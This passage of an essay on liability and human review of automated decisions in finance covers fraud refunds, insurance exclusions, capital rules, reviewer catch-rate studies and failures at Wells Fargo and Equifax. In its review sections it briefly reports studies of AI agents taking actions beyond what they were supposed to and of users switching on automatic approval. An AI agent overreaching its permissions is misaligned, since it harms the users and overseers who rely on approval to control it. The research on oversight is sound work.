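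The equal split is a practical version of loss-sharing. The sending bank can question an unusual payment, and the receiving bank can look for accounts that fraudsters use. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before the scheme, so they had much less reason to look.

In the 18 months to 31 March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that the scheme covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The share is lower when frauds outside the scheme are included, though Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all APP losses. The share ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they record claims and apply the exceptions differently. One firm turned down more than a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others never used that exception. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*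 (2026) reports that the regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on making the results more consistent.

The scheme seems to have reduced fraud as well as moving its cost. The value of APP fraud in the first year was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics set this against the firms' extra spending on prevention and administration:

| Estimated yearly effect | £ million |
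|---|---|
| Fall in fraud covered by the scheme | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs, apart from refunds | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in frauds that victims have yet to report | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the scheme caused most of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to +8** |

Refunds don't appear in the table because they move money from banks to victims. Frontier Economics considers the estimates conservative, since fraud would probably have grown without the scheme. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Apart from what firms said in interviews, the main evidence that the scheme caused the fall is that fraud fell most at the firms that had the most of it. That fits the theory, but firms with unusually bad figures one year also tend to improve the next by chance.

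UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts claims when firms close them, while Frontier Economics counts frauds when they happen. Victims of investment scams may take years to notice, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were probably for frauds that predate the scheme. Frontier Economics says the two datasets agree once it uses the same dates and leaves out investment scams.

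Customers don't seem to have become careless in the way Shavell's model would predict. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour. But a survey found that only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn about it.

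The evidence supports the argument about care better than the argument about volume. Firms strengthened their fraud controls, but the number of transfers kept growing, and no firm is known to have left the market because of the scheme. The closest firms came to cutting activity was adding obstacles to risky payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks may earn enough from their customers to make the refunds worth paying. If so, one wouldn't expect strict liability to shrink the business.

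UK Finance also objects that banks alone pay, even though most scams begin online or by telephone. This is a serious complaint under Calabresi's test, because a social media company may be able to remove a fraudster's advertisement more cheaply than a bank can spot the payments that follow. The regulator agrees that technology and telecoms companies should do more. A three-way split would be a natural next step, though someone would have to trace each fraud to the platform where it began.

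Payments by AI agents raise a further problem, since the scheme deals with people deceived by fraudsters. If a customer's shopping agent pays a fake seller, it isn't obvious whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

### Passing the loss to suppliers and insurers

A bank that compensates its customers may try to recover the money from the supplier of the faulty model, but it may not get much. The opinion article in American Banker says that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees and promise clients little other protection, though it gives no figures on how common such terms are. Suppose a bank pays £600,000 a year for a fraud score, and a bad update costs it £5 million. Under such a cap, the supplier would owe at most £600,000, or 12% of the loss, even if it alone could have prevented the fault.

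Removing the cap might not help, because a small supplier with 40 such clients would go bankrupt before it had paid them all. It is simpler for customers if the bank pays them first and then argues with its supplier. A bank that knows it will bear most of the loss also has a reason to negotiate a higher cap, test updates before using them and keep a second supplier.

Insurance is another way to pass on the loss, but in 2026 American insurers began preparing to exclude AI from some policies. In January, ISO, which writes the industry's standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They remove cover under general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

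These exclusions probably matter less to lenders than the publicity suggests. A wrongly refused mortgage is not one of those injuries, so a general liability policy would rarely have paid for it. The exclusions also apply only to systems that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A system that produces ordinary credit scores may fall outside that definition, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

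An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 is a bigger threat. It removes cover for almost any use of AI from policies for directors' liability and professional errors, the policies a bank would claim on after a costly mistake. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, expects AI exclusions to spread rapidly to most types of policy. But nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt them, and she thinks some will instead cover the risk for a higher premium. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes one such product, from the start-up Armilla and Lloyd's.

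Correlated failures give insurers a good reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance a year of a £10 million claim. It will pay an average of £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will get five or more claims in a year about once in 300 years. If all the banks use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still £10 million, but once in 100 years the insurer owes £1 billion.

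### Capital for operational risk

Losses that a bank can't pass on fall first on its shareholders. Regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses don't immediately threaten depositors or taxpayers. Part of the requirement covers operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, systems or people, or from outside events.

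From 1 January 2027, the UK will use a new formula to calculate a bank's basic requirement. The formula multiplies a figure based mainly on the bank's income by a number that can reflect its past losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has set that number at 1 for every bank, so past losses will have no effect, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* (2026). Two banks with the same income will have the same basic requirement even if one loses £1 million a year to its software's mistakes and the other loses £50 million. In the invented example, a hard decision would add as much to the requirement as an easy one, because both earn £2.

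Supervisors can make up for this with an additional capital requirement, Pillar 2A, which covers risks that the basic requirement misses, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS15/26* (2026). Howden's *Pillar 2A under the spotlight*, an insurance broker's summary of the policy, says that supervisors may use their judgement about how much past losses matter. For losses from misconduct, they will concentrate on currently unknown events. They won't let a bank reduce the requirement by buying insurance. A supervisor who thought a bank's payment agents were risky could therefore make the bank hold more capital for them.

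Capital doesn't compensate anybody, though, and it covers only losses that would fall on the bank. If an applicant loses £5,000 when a house purchase falls through, and the law leaves her to bear that loss, no capital rule will account for it. Capital can make a liability rule credible by ensuring that the bank can pay, but it can't replace the rule.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adopts a form of strict liability that expressly includes software and AI. People are entitled to compensation for damage from a defective product without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and that it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A bank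 that builds a model for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

But the directive does very little for victims of bad financial decisions. It covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves create liability. Pure economic loss is money lost for reasons other than injury or damage, such as the higher interest a borrower pays after a wrongful refusal.

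The woman with the mixed-up file would therefore have no claim under the directive for the house she lost. If the episode caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she might have a claim for that, which would include related losses such as missed wages. She probably couldn't claim for the corrupted record itself, because the agency uses it for business. The directive leaves other routes to compensation open, including contract and data protection law.

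Even for the harms the law covers, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is much harder to prove than reasonable care. A fault that testers could have found by checking 300,000 cases was discoverable, even if that test would have been too expensive. The defence would matter most for a new kind of failure.

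### Higher prices and customers who lose the service

If institutions had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would pass some of the cost on to customers. In Shavell's model this is an advantage, because customers can then see the service's full cost, including the harm, in its price. The extra money also buys them compensation when things go wrong.

The burden can be uneven, however. Frontier Economics found that for most British payment firms, the yearly cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one firm it rose by 2.6%. Heavy costs for small firms could eventually leave customers with fewer banks to choose from.

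A greater worry is that institutions might abandon risky customers. Suppose the 100,000 people in the hard segment are recent immigrants and young adults with short credit records. If they can't afford another £1, the firm will close the segment, and the people whom liability was supposed to protect will lose the service. The firm may not have to refuse them, because it can stop taking their applications, and then there is no wrong decision to compensate.

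One answer is to spread the cost over the easy decisions. The £1 loss on each hard decision comes to £100,000 a year, or about 11p for each easy one. But a competitor that served only easy customers could charge 11p less, so spreading the cost would require a rule that applied to every firm, or a public subsidy. Either would be worthwhile only if access to the service is worth more than the hard customers can pay. That is probably true of a basic bank account, but it may not be true of an expensive short-term loan.

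### Harms that are hard to prove or price

Fraud victims usually find out that they have lost money and how much, but a wrongly refused borrower may not know either. To be compensated, she would have to show that the refusal was a mistake, which is difficult when nobody can observe whether she would have repaid. She would then have to estimate how much she lost by not getting the house or business.

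The argument for making institutions pay can fail if too few victims claim. In the hard segment, the firm earns £2 a decision and the harm is £3, so it stops only if it expects successful claims to make it pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. If only one victim in five claims, the firm expects to pay £0.60 a decision and carries on. It also has a reason not to look for its own errors, since every one it finds could become a claim.

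A court could multiply each award by five to make up for the missing claims, but it would have to know that only one victim in five makes a claim, and the other four would still get nothing. Independent auditors could instead estimate the number of wrong refusals from a sample, and the lender could pay a fixed amount for each into a fund. The lender would then pay for victims who never came forward. But auditors can't see how refused applicants would have repaid either, so the method would work better for errors with a clear right answer, such as misread records.

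### Payment as permission to harm

Suppose the firm earned £5 on each hard decision instead of £2. It could pay the full £3 of harm, keep £2 and carry on indefinitely. An economist would call this the right result, since the decisions are worth more than they cost. A defender of human review would object that the woman who lost her house never agreed to sell it, and that she wanted someone to read her papers.

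Shavell assumes that money can make up for the harm, and he notes that the conclusion about customers fails for harms such as death, which money can't repair. Some effects of financial decisions are also hard to repair with money, such as the humiliation of being refused because of one's race. A lender that budgeted for discrimination claims as a normal business cost would be doing something wrong even if it compensated every claimant.

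Strict liability for the remaining harm can coexist with other duties. British banks that refund fraud victims must still follow the rules on preventing fraud. Similarly, a lender could owe compensation for errors it couldn't have avoided, while discrimination would remain illegal even if the lender compensated the victims. But a regulator might relax the other duties because victims are getting paid. If a lender could have corrected the woman's file with a five-minute review costing £1.90, paying her afterwards is a poor substitute for the review.

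## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems

A five-minute review would have helped the woman with the mixed-up file only if the reviewer had noticed that the debts weren't hers. The three views first differ on how often reviewers notice such errors. A lender that skips human review to save £1.90 is hard to defend if reviewers catch most errors, but if they catch very few, the lender might do better to spend the money on monitoring or compensation.

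The examples so far have assumed a catch rate of 60%. The main experiments on lending measure profit, late payment or the overall quality of decisions, so they can't replace that assumption with a measured rate. Researchers have measured catch rates mostly in other kinds of work.

### Car loans decided by people or by software

The largest lending experiment compared people with software instead of asking them to check it. In 2013, one of the ten biggest American car lenders introduced an automated underwriting system and ran it alongside its human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships in *Rise of the Machines*. The lender had randomly assigned each application to a person or the system.

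About 140,000 applications became loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and borrowers defaulted on them 6.8% less often. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest.

Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did about as well as an automated system on simple, low-risk car loans but worse on complex ones. This weakens the case for automating the easy loans and sending the hard ones to a loan officer. But part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender restricted risky loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters who wanted to win business approved many loans just below that limit, at low interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the automated system than for the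 underwriters. A lender could close some of the gap by changing underwriters' incentives.

The experiment measures profit and default, but it can't show how often reviewers catch the machine's errors, because the underwriters never saw the machine's decisions. It also has the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how the refused applicants would have repaid. A fault in 1 application in 100,000 would have affected about 20 of the 2 million, far too few to show up in average profits.

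### Lenders who can adjust a model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing human review. They worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. All 428 suppliers saw the credit line the model recommended, and a random half also got a slider that let them raise or lower it.

Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Nearly all the gain came from private firms with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. The slider made no detectable difference for better-documented firms. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, it made late payment worse. Suppliers with the slider may have accepted some risk to sell more, since their orders grew much faster.

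The platform didn't save the slider settings, so Costello and colleagues had to infer how the slider was used from the amounts lent. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. Still, the result makes sense, because people helped where they had information the model lacked. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, gives two examples of such information from consumer lending: a fall in income because the applicant is receiving parental benefits, and a property that could serve as collateral.

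*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another field experiment, in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators got and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the algorithm was usually right and that evaluators improved decisions by correcting a small number of its mistakes. When they disagreed with it too often, decisions got worse. They did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons were inconsistent with each other. The collaboration also reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is probably the best evidence for human review in lending, although it measures the overall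 quality of decisions, not the share of errors that people caught.

Evaluators also need time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose officers interview each applicant for about 30 minutes after seeing the AI's recommendation. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the AI's terms added to profit on average, but they added less at the busiest hours, around national holidays, and when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown. The study covers only approved loans and can only estimate what the AI's terms would have earned.

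The same lender fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought loan officers back in 2023. One reason was a new cap on interest rates, which stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more. Another was that the lender wanted customers whom the data described less well.

### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested the fairness of decisions by 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

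The second group followed the AI's advice as often as the others followed the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

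Participants had only a few euros at stake, and bank officers might behave better with real applicants. But the bias ran throughout the AI's advice and participants had been warned about it, so a rarer or hidden bias would surely be harder to resist. The evidence favours system-level oversight, and *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and that institutions also need fairer systems, training and monitoring of results.

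### Automation bias

Ben Green's doubts about oversight rules build on experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019. Online participants predicted how criminal defendants would behave before trial and, in later work, whether borrowers would repay. Those who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging when the score was wrong. The experiments measured accuracy and fairness, and the participants weren't judges or loan officers.

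*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. When experts did their usual kind of work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Experienced underwriters therefore probably defer to a machine less readily than laboratory studies suggest.

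Professionals can still become less attentive when the machine is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI made less effort. Suppose a lender improves its model so that 1% of decisions are wrong instead of 2%, but its reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The model makes half as many errors, but the share of wrong decisions after review falls only from 0.8% to 0.7%. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about this.

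### Measured catch rates

Two studies counted how many errors people caught. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an AI agent asked participants to approve actions, some of which went beyond what it was supposed to do.

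| What people checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| AI ratings that were wrong by 2 points | 29% |
| AI ratings that were wrong by 3 points | 41% |
| AI ratings that were wrong by 4 points | 55% |
| Overreaching actions, with the agent asking for approval | 60% |
| Overreaching actions, with participants' own rules deciding when it asked | 33% |

The last row covers only the actions that the participants' rules sent to them, so it isn't a fair comparison with the row above. But among the first 94 participants, the group that wrote rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in total, which suggests that writing sensible limits for an agent is hard.

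The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Neither study is about finance, though approving an agent's actions is quite similar to approving its payments.

When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a debt buyer can ask the court for a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the person's wages. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check more than a dozen requirements for each request in about four minutes, although the average file is 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students re-examined 188 approved cases, spending an average of 14 minutes on each.

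A longer review found that the court should have rejected 4% of the cases outright and reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, the debt buyer should have corrected errors first. These figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the sample contains only cases that the court eventually granted. Attorneys may have caught other errors and sent the papers back for correction. The attorneys were also checking companies' claims, not a machine's decisions. But they are trained staff working at a normal pace, and they let through serious errors that the longer review found.

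Worledge and colleagues also built an AI assistant that points reviewers to the relevant passages. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. So reviewers can improve if the institution makes the evidence easier to find.

### When errors are rare

About a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* contained planted errors. In the financial group from the earlier example, only 0.1% of decisions are wrong, and there is good reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people monitoring for a signal are less likely to detect it as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images often missed rare targets. Newly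 trained airport screeners missed them too.

Reviewers may check less because they are tired, but checking less can also be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a financial brief that takes 27 minutes to check in full, where a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking every line saves time on average only if the error rate is above 4.5% (27/600). In the paper's test, an AI reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, though not exactly as the theory predicts. A human reviewer who has seen 500 correct decisions in a row may make a similar calculation without noticing.

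False alarms are also a problem. At the rates from *EduPanel*, reviewers who examined 10,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, would catch about 4 errors and object to about 1,000 correct decisions. They would probably learn to object less often, and would then miss more of the errors.

We cannot tell from any of the lending experiments how large this effect is. Some rare errors are also easy to see, such as a foreign credit record attached to an applicant who supposedly has no credit history. A lender therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers catch the kinds of error its own system makes.

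### Review in real operations

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through an automated system. The software compared treatments with a list of conditions Cigna would pay for, and the doctors signed refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account.

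A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each refusal could sign 3,000 an hour, compared with 12 if each review took five minutes. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so if the figure is right, the doctors weren't reviewing cases. If there was little to review because the software only applied a list that people had written, then the list needs checking instead, and the doctor's signature gives the patient no added protection.

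At Citigroup in May 2022, software was checking a person's work instead of the other way round. A London trader selling a basket of shares entered the wrong size and created an order thousands of times too large. The system displayed hundreds of warnings in one window, and the trader could dismiss them without reading them all. Automatic limits blocked part of the order, but a trading program began selling the rest before the trader noticed and cancelled it. British regulators later fined the bank.

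People who see harmless warnings every day learn to click past them, so the fault was not only the trader's. A single message showing the order's total value would probably have worked better than hundreds of separate warnings. A hard limit that rejected the whole order would have been better still, because it wouldn't have depended on anyone reading a warning.

Human review of AI agents can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing harm and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effects. People report harm more often than uneventful use, so these counts don't measure how often approval works.

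Survey results are more encouraging. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they checked them significantly. Only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover all sectors, not just finance, and the ICO's own study of recruitment found that employers often overestimated their human involvement. Even an organisation that checks every output can miss most of the errors.

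### Planting known errors

The most direct way for an institution to measure its reviewers' catch rate is to plant errors in cases where it already knows the correct decision, as in the earlier example of 200 wrong refusals. The measured rate depends on where and how often it plants them.

Suppose each reviewer at the financial group examines 84 random decisions a day. With 0.1% of decisions wrong, a reviewer sees a wrong one about once every 12 days. If the group plants one more wrong decision per reviewer each day, reviewers see errors about 13 times as often and may become more alert. If they do, a week-long test would overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. The group can avoid this by running the test permanently. This adds one five-minute review per reviewer per day, at a cost of about £1.90, and the extra alertness is itself a benefit.

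The group should also plant errors before the software decides which cases to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefit payments, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64%. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces the total to 48%, and fewer jurisdictions meet their accuracy target. A bank that planted errors only among flagged cases would measure how often people correct flagged errors and could easily mistake that for the combined rate.

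Reporting the catch rate for each kind of error separately also helps. If reviewers catch 95% of misspelled names and 25% of mixed-up credit files, the average is 60%, but a person with a mixed-up file still has a 75% chance that reviewers will miss it.

### Recording a judgement before showing the machine's

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss but not why. To find out why, the institution can ask reviewers to record their own decision before showing them the software's.

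Suppose reviewers see 100 cases that the software has decided wrongly. Before seeing the software's answer, they decide 70 correctly. After seeing it, they abandon 20 of those correct decisions, leaving 50. Automation bias accounts for 20 of the 50 missed errors. The other 30 come from missing evidence or poor judgement, so hiding the software's recommendation wouldn't prevent them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this method and defines over-reliance as the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong. Here that is 20 of the 70 initially correct decisions, or about 29%.

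*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. In 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, participants gave up their first answer for incorrect advice, which the paper classed as automation bias. These rates are fairly low, but people who have just committed to an answer may be harder to sway than reviewers who see the machine's answer first. Having reviewers decide each case before seeing the machine's answer also takes longer, so most lenders would do this only for a sample.

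### Why an override rate proves little

Institutions often know only their override rate, because it takes no extra work to count. Suppose three teams each review 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong:

| Team | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Guessing | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
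| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two teams both override the software at a rate exactly equal to its error rate, but one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. The lender would be better off with the team that approves everything than with the team that guesses.

An override rate can still prove that review is weak. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that reviewers change, the override rate is:

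*O* = *ce* + *f*(1 − *e*)

The second term can't be negative, so *c* is at most *O*/*e*. If an independent audit finds that 10% of decisions are wrong and reviewers override 3%, they catch at most 30% of the errors, even if every override is right. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers catch many errors, because they may be overriding correct decisions.

Human reviewers can do little better than guessing at which automated outputs are wrong. In *EduPanel*, experts revised 17% of ratings when the AI was right and 21% when its output contained a planted error. In a loan experiment by Wang and colleagues, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but barely changed how many they made, so the override rate alone would not have revealed the improvement.

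A reviewer's agreement with the system is just as hard to interpret. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who comply with an accurate system will perform well without exercising any judgement. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, suggests recording whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, changed a correct output or passed an unclear case to someone else. An institution can identify all four outcomes in a sample of cases for which it knows the right answers.

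### What would settle the dispute

How high a catch rate has to be depends on the decision. By the same break-even reasoning as before, a £1.90 review needs a catch rate of at least £1.90 divided by the average harm that errors do per decision. With invented figures for error rates and harm:

| Decision | Share wrong | Harm from each | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 card payment | 0.1% | £4 | Impossible |
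| Frozen account | 5% | £100 | 38% |
| Mortgage refusal | 10% | £5,000 | 0.4% |

For mortgage refusals, even reviewers who are quite poor at catching errors would be worth their cost, as long as they didn't overturn too many correct refusals. Better measurements of catch rates would matter most for decisions in between, such as frozen accounts. Reviewers there would need to catch 38% of errors to be worth their cost, and that rate is within the range found in experiments.

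In credit decisions, planted errors can show how well loan officers spot false records, but not whether officers judge risk better than the model, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they approve (the selective labels problem). To compare their judgement, a lender could approve a random sample of the applications on which the officer and the model disagree. If the applicants the officers favoured repaid more often than those the model favoured, the officers' judgement would be worth paying for.

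Nobody can review a card payment decision in time, so an issuer could test the follow-up instead. Its analysts would telephone a random half of the customers whose payments look doubtful, and the issuer would compare losses and complaints between the two halves. To test money-laundering checks, a bank could insert invented transfer patterns into a copy of its data and count how many both the software and the investigators miss.

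An insurer could have a second handler decide a sample of refused claims again, with no time limit and without seeing the first result. If the second handler reversed many of the refusals, the first review wasn't working. Trading firms could run unannounced drills by placing an order that is far too large on a test system and timing how long the supervisor takes to stop it.

Tests of human review of payments by AI agents should also vary what the reviewer sees. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who sees only the final payment request would never see that evidence. A company could plant forged invoices and compare reviewers who see only the payment request with reviewers who also see the delivery record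 that contradicts it.

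## What monitoring caught and missed in real failures

Planting errors tests the people who check a system, but not how an institution responds once someone finds a real fault. Five failures with detailed public records offer some evidence of that. They also bear on the second disagreement between the three views, which is whether oversight of a whole system finds errors that reviewers of single cases would miss. Four happened at American financial companies. The fifth was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which collected welfare debts for the government but relied on the kind of automated calculation a lender might use.

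### A fee inside Wells Fargo's calculation

When an American homeowner falls behind on a mortgage, the bank can sometimes modify the loan's terms instead of foreclosing. Wells Fargo used software to estimate whether a modified loan would be worth more to the bank than the existing one. A federal programme that began in 2009 required it to make this estimate and to offer a trial modification if the modified loan would be worth more.

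One input was the cost of foreclosure lawyers, which the programme capped. Schrag, Bloomfield and colleagues, the lawyers for a group of borrowers, explained in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2020) that the software added the cap to the actual fees instead of using it as an upper limit. If a borrower's legal fees were $1,200 and the cap was $2,000 (invented figures), the software used $3,200 instead of $1,200. For a borrower who only just qualified, the extra $2,000 could turn an offer into a refusal.

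Wells Fargo did not charge customers the inflated fees its software calculated, according to a company filing quoted in the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2021) from a later lawsuit. Borrowers therefore couldn't find the error on a bill, and an employee reading the refusal would have had to recalculate the fee to notice it. The complaint describes how the bank refused Ethan Ryder a loan modification in February 2012. He sold his home in August 2013 and first heard of the error in a letter dated September 2018, which came with a cheque for $15,000.

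Wells Fargo's own staff did find the fault. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bank knew about it by late 2013. It reviewed the problem, concluded that borrowers' chances of a modification were unaffected, and tried to correct the fee calculation anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked. (Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

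The number of known victims grew as the bank kept looking. In August 2018 it reported about 625 wrong refusals, of which 400 had ended in foreclosure, and set aside $8 million for the customers. Fortune (2018) reported that by November the count had risen to 870 wrong refusals and 545 foreclosures. Four years later, the CFPB counted about 3,200 affected accounts and $77.2 million in payments to borrowers. The CFPB's count may include a wider range of wrong outcomes, but the bank's first count was clearly far too low.

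A chart of total refusals probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The 3,200 accounts work out to about 400 a year over eight years, at one of the country's largest mortgage servicers. If the fault was there from the software's first day, the chart also wouldn't have shown a sudden jump.

A one-line rule that raised an alert whenever the fee exceeded the cap would have worked much better. It would have triggered for the first borrower with any legal fees, because the cap plus the fees is always more than the cap, even where the wrong fee made no difference to the decision. A faulty input is usually easier to find than the wrong decisions it causes, because it affects many more cases.

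The rule would have missed some of the later errors, which Wells Fargo traced to the maximum fees themselves. To find those, somebody had to compare the software's list of maximum fees with the official one, or recalculate a few dozen refusals from the programme's rules. Neither check is expensive. According to the complaint, Wells Fargo promised the OCC in 2011 that it would test its automated tools better, but the OCC found in 2015 that its testing was still inadequate.

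The CFPB's order also covers a failure in which people did review the cases. From at least 2011 until October 2016, software picked out accounts with suspicious deposits and passed them to employees. Wells Fargo usually responded by freezing all the customer's money, including money unrelated to the deposit, for an average of at least two weeks. More than a million customers lost access to their accounts. In its announcement of the order, the CFPB blamed a faulty filter, but the freezing policy surely made things much worse. Better case review alone could not have limited the freezes to the suspect deposits, because an employee who reviewed a case carefully and then followed the policy would still have frozen the customer's rent money. Wells Fargo later began holding only the suspect deposit where that was enough.

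### Faults that arrived with new code

Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, sold wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022. The CFPB found that it had put "test code" on a live scoring server. Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, told its clients that about 12% of the scores Equifax released between 17 March and 6 April may have been incorrect, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. Equifax itself estimated that fewer than 300,000 people's scores moved by 25 points or more, and its first analysis suggested that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision.

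A loan officer couldn't have caught Equifax's scoring fault, because a score of 680 looks as normal as a score of 705. An applicant who checked her credit file would probably have found it correct, since the fault was in the scoring. But Equifax could have kept a set of files with known scores and rescored them every morning. If a fault changes 12% of scores, 24 random files have a 95% chance of revealing it, so with such a set Equifax would very likely have found the fault on the first day.

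After finding the error, Equifax also had to tell lenders and consumers about it. According to Newser, the company installed a fix on 6 April, started telling lenders in May and made a public statement in August, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the errors. Someone a lender wrongly refused in March could have spent months without knowing there was anything to appeal.

In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty, partly for how it handled consumers' disputes. According to the CFPB (2025), Equifax sent some people automatic letters saying both that it had verified the disputed information as accurate and that it had deleted it. Deleted information could also return when a different company reported it, for example after a lender sold the debt. The woman with the mixed-up file could get the stranger's debts removed and find them back a year later. A company that handles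 disputes this badly also can't rely on complaints to learn about its own faults.

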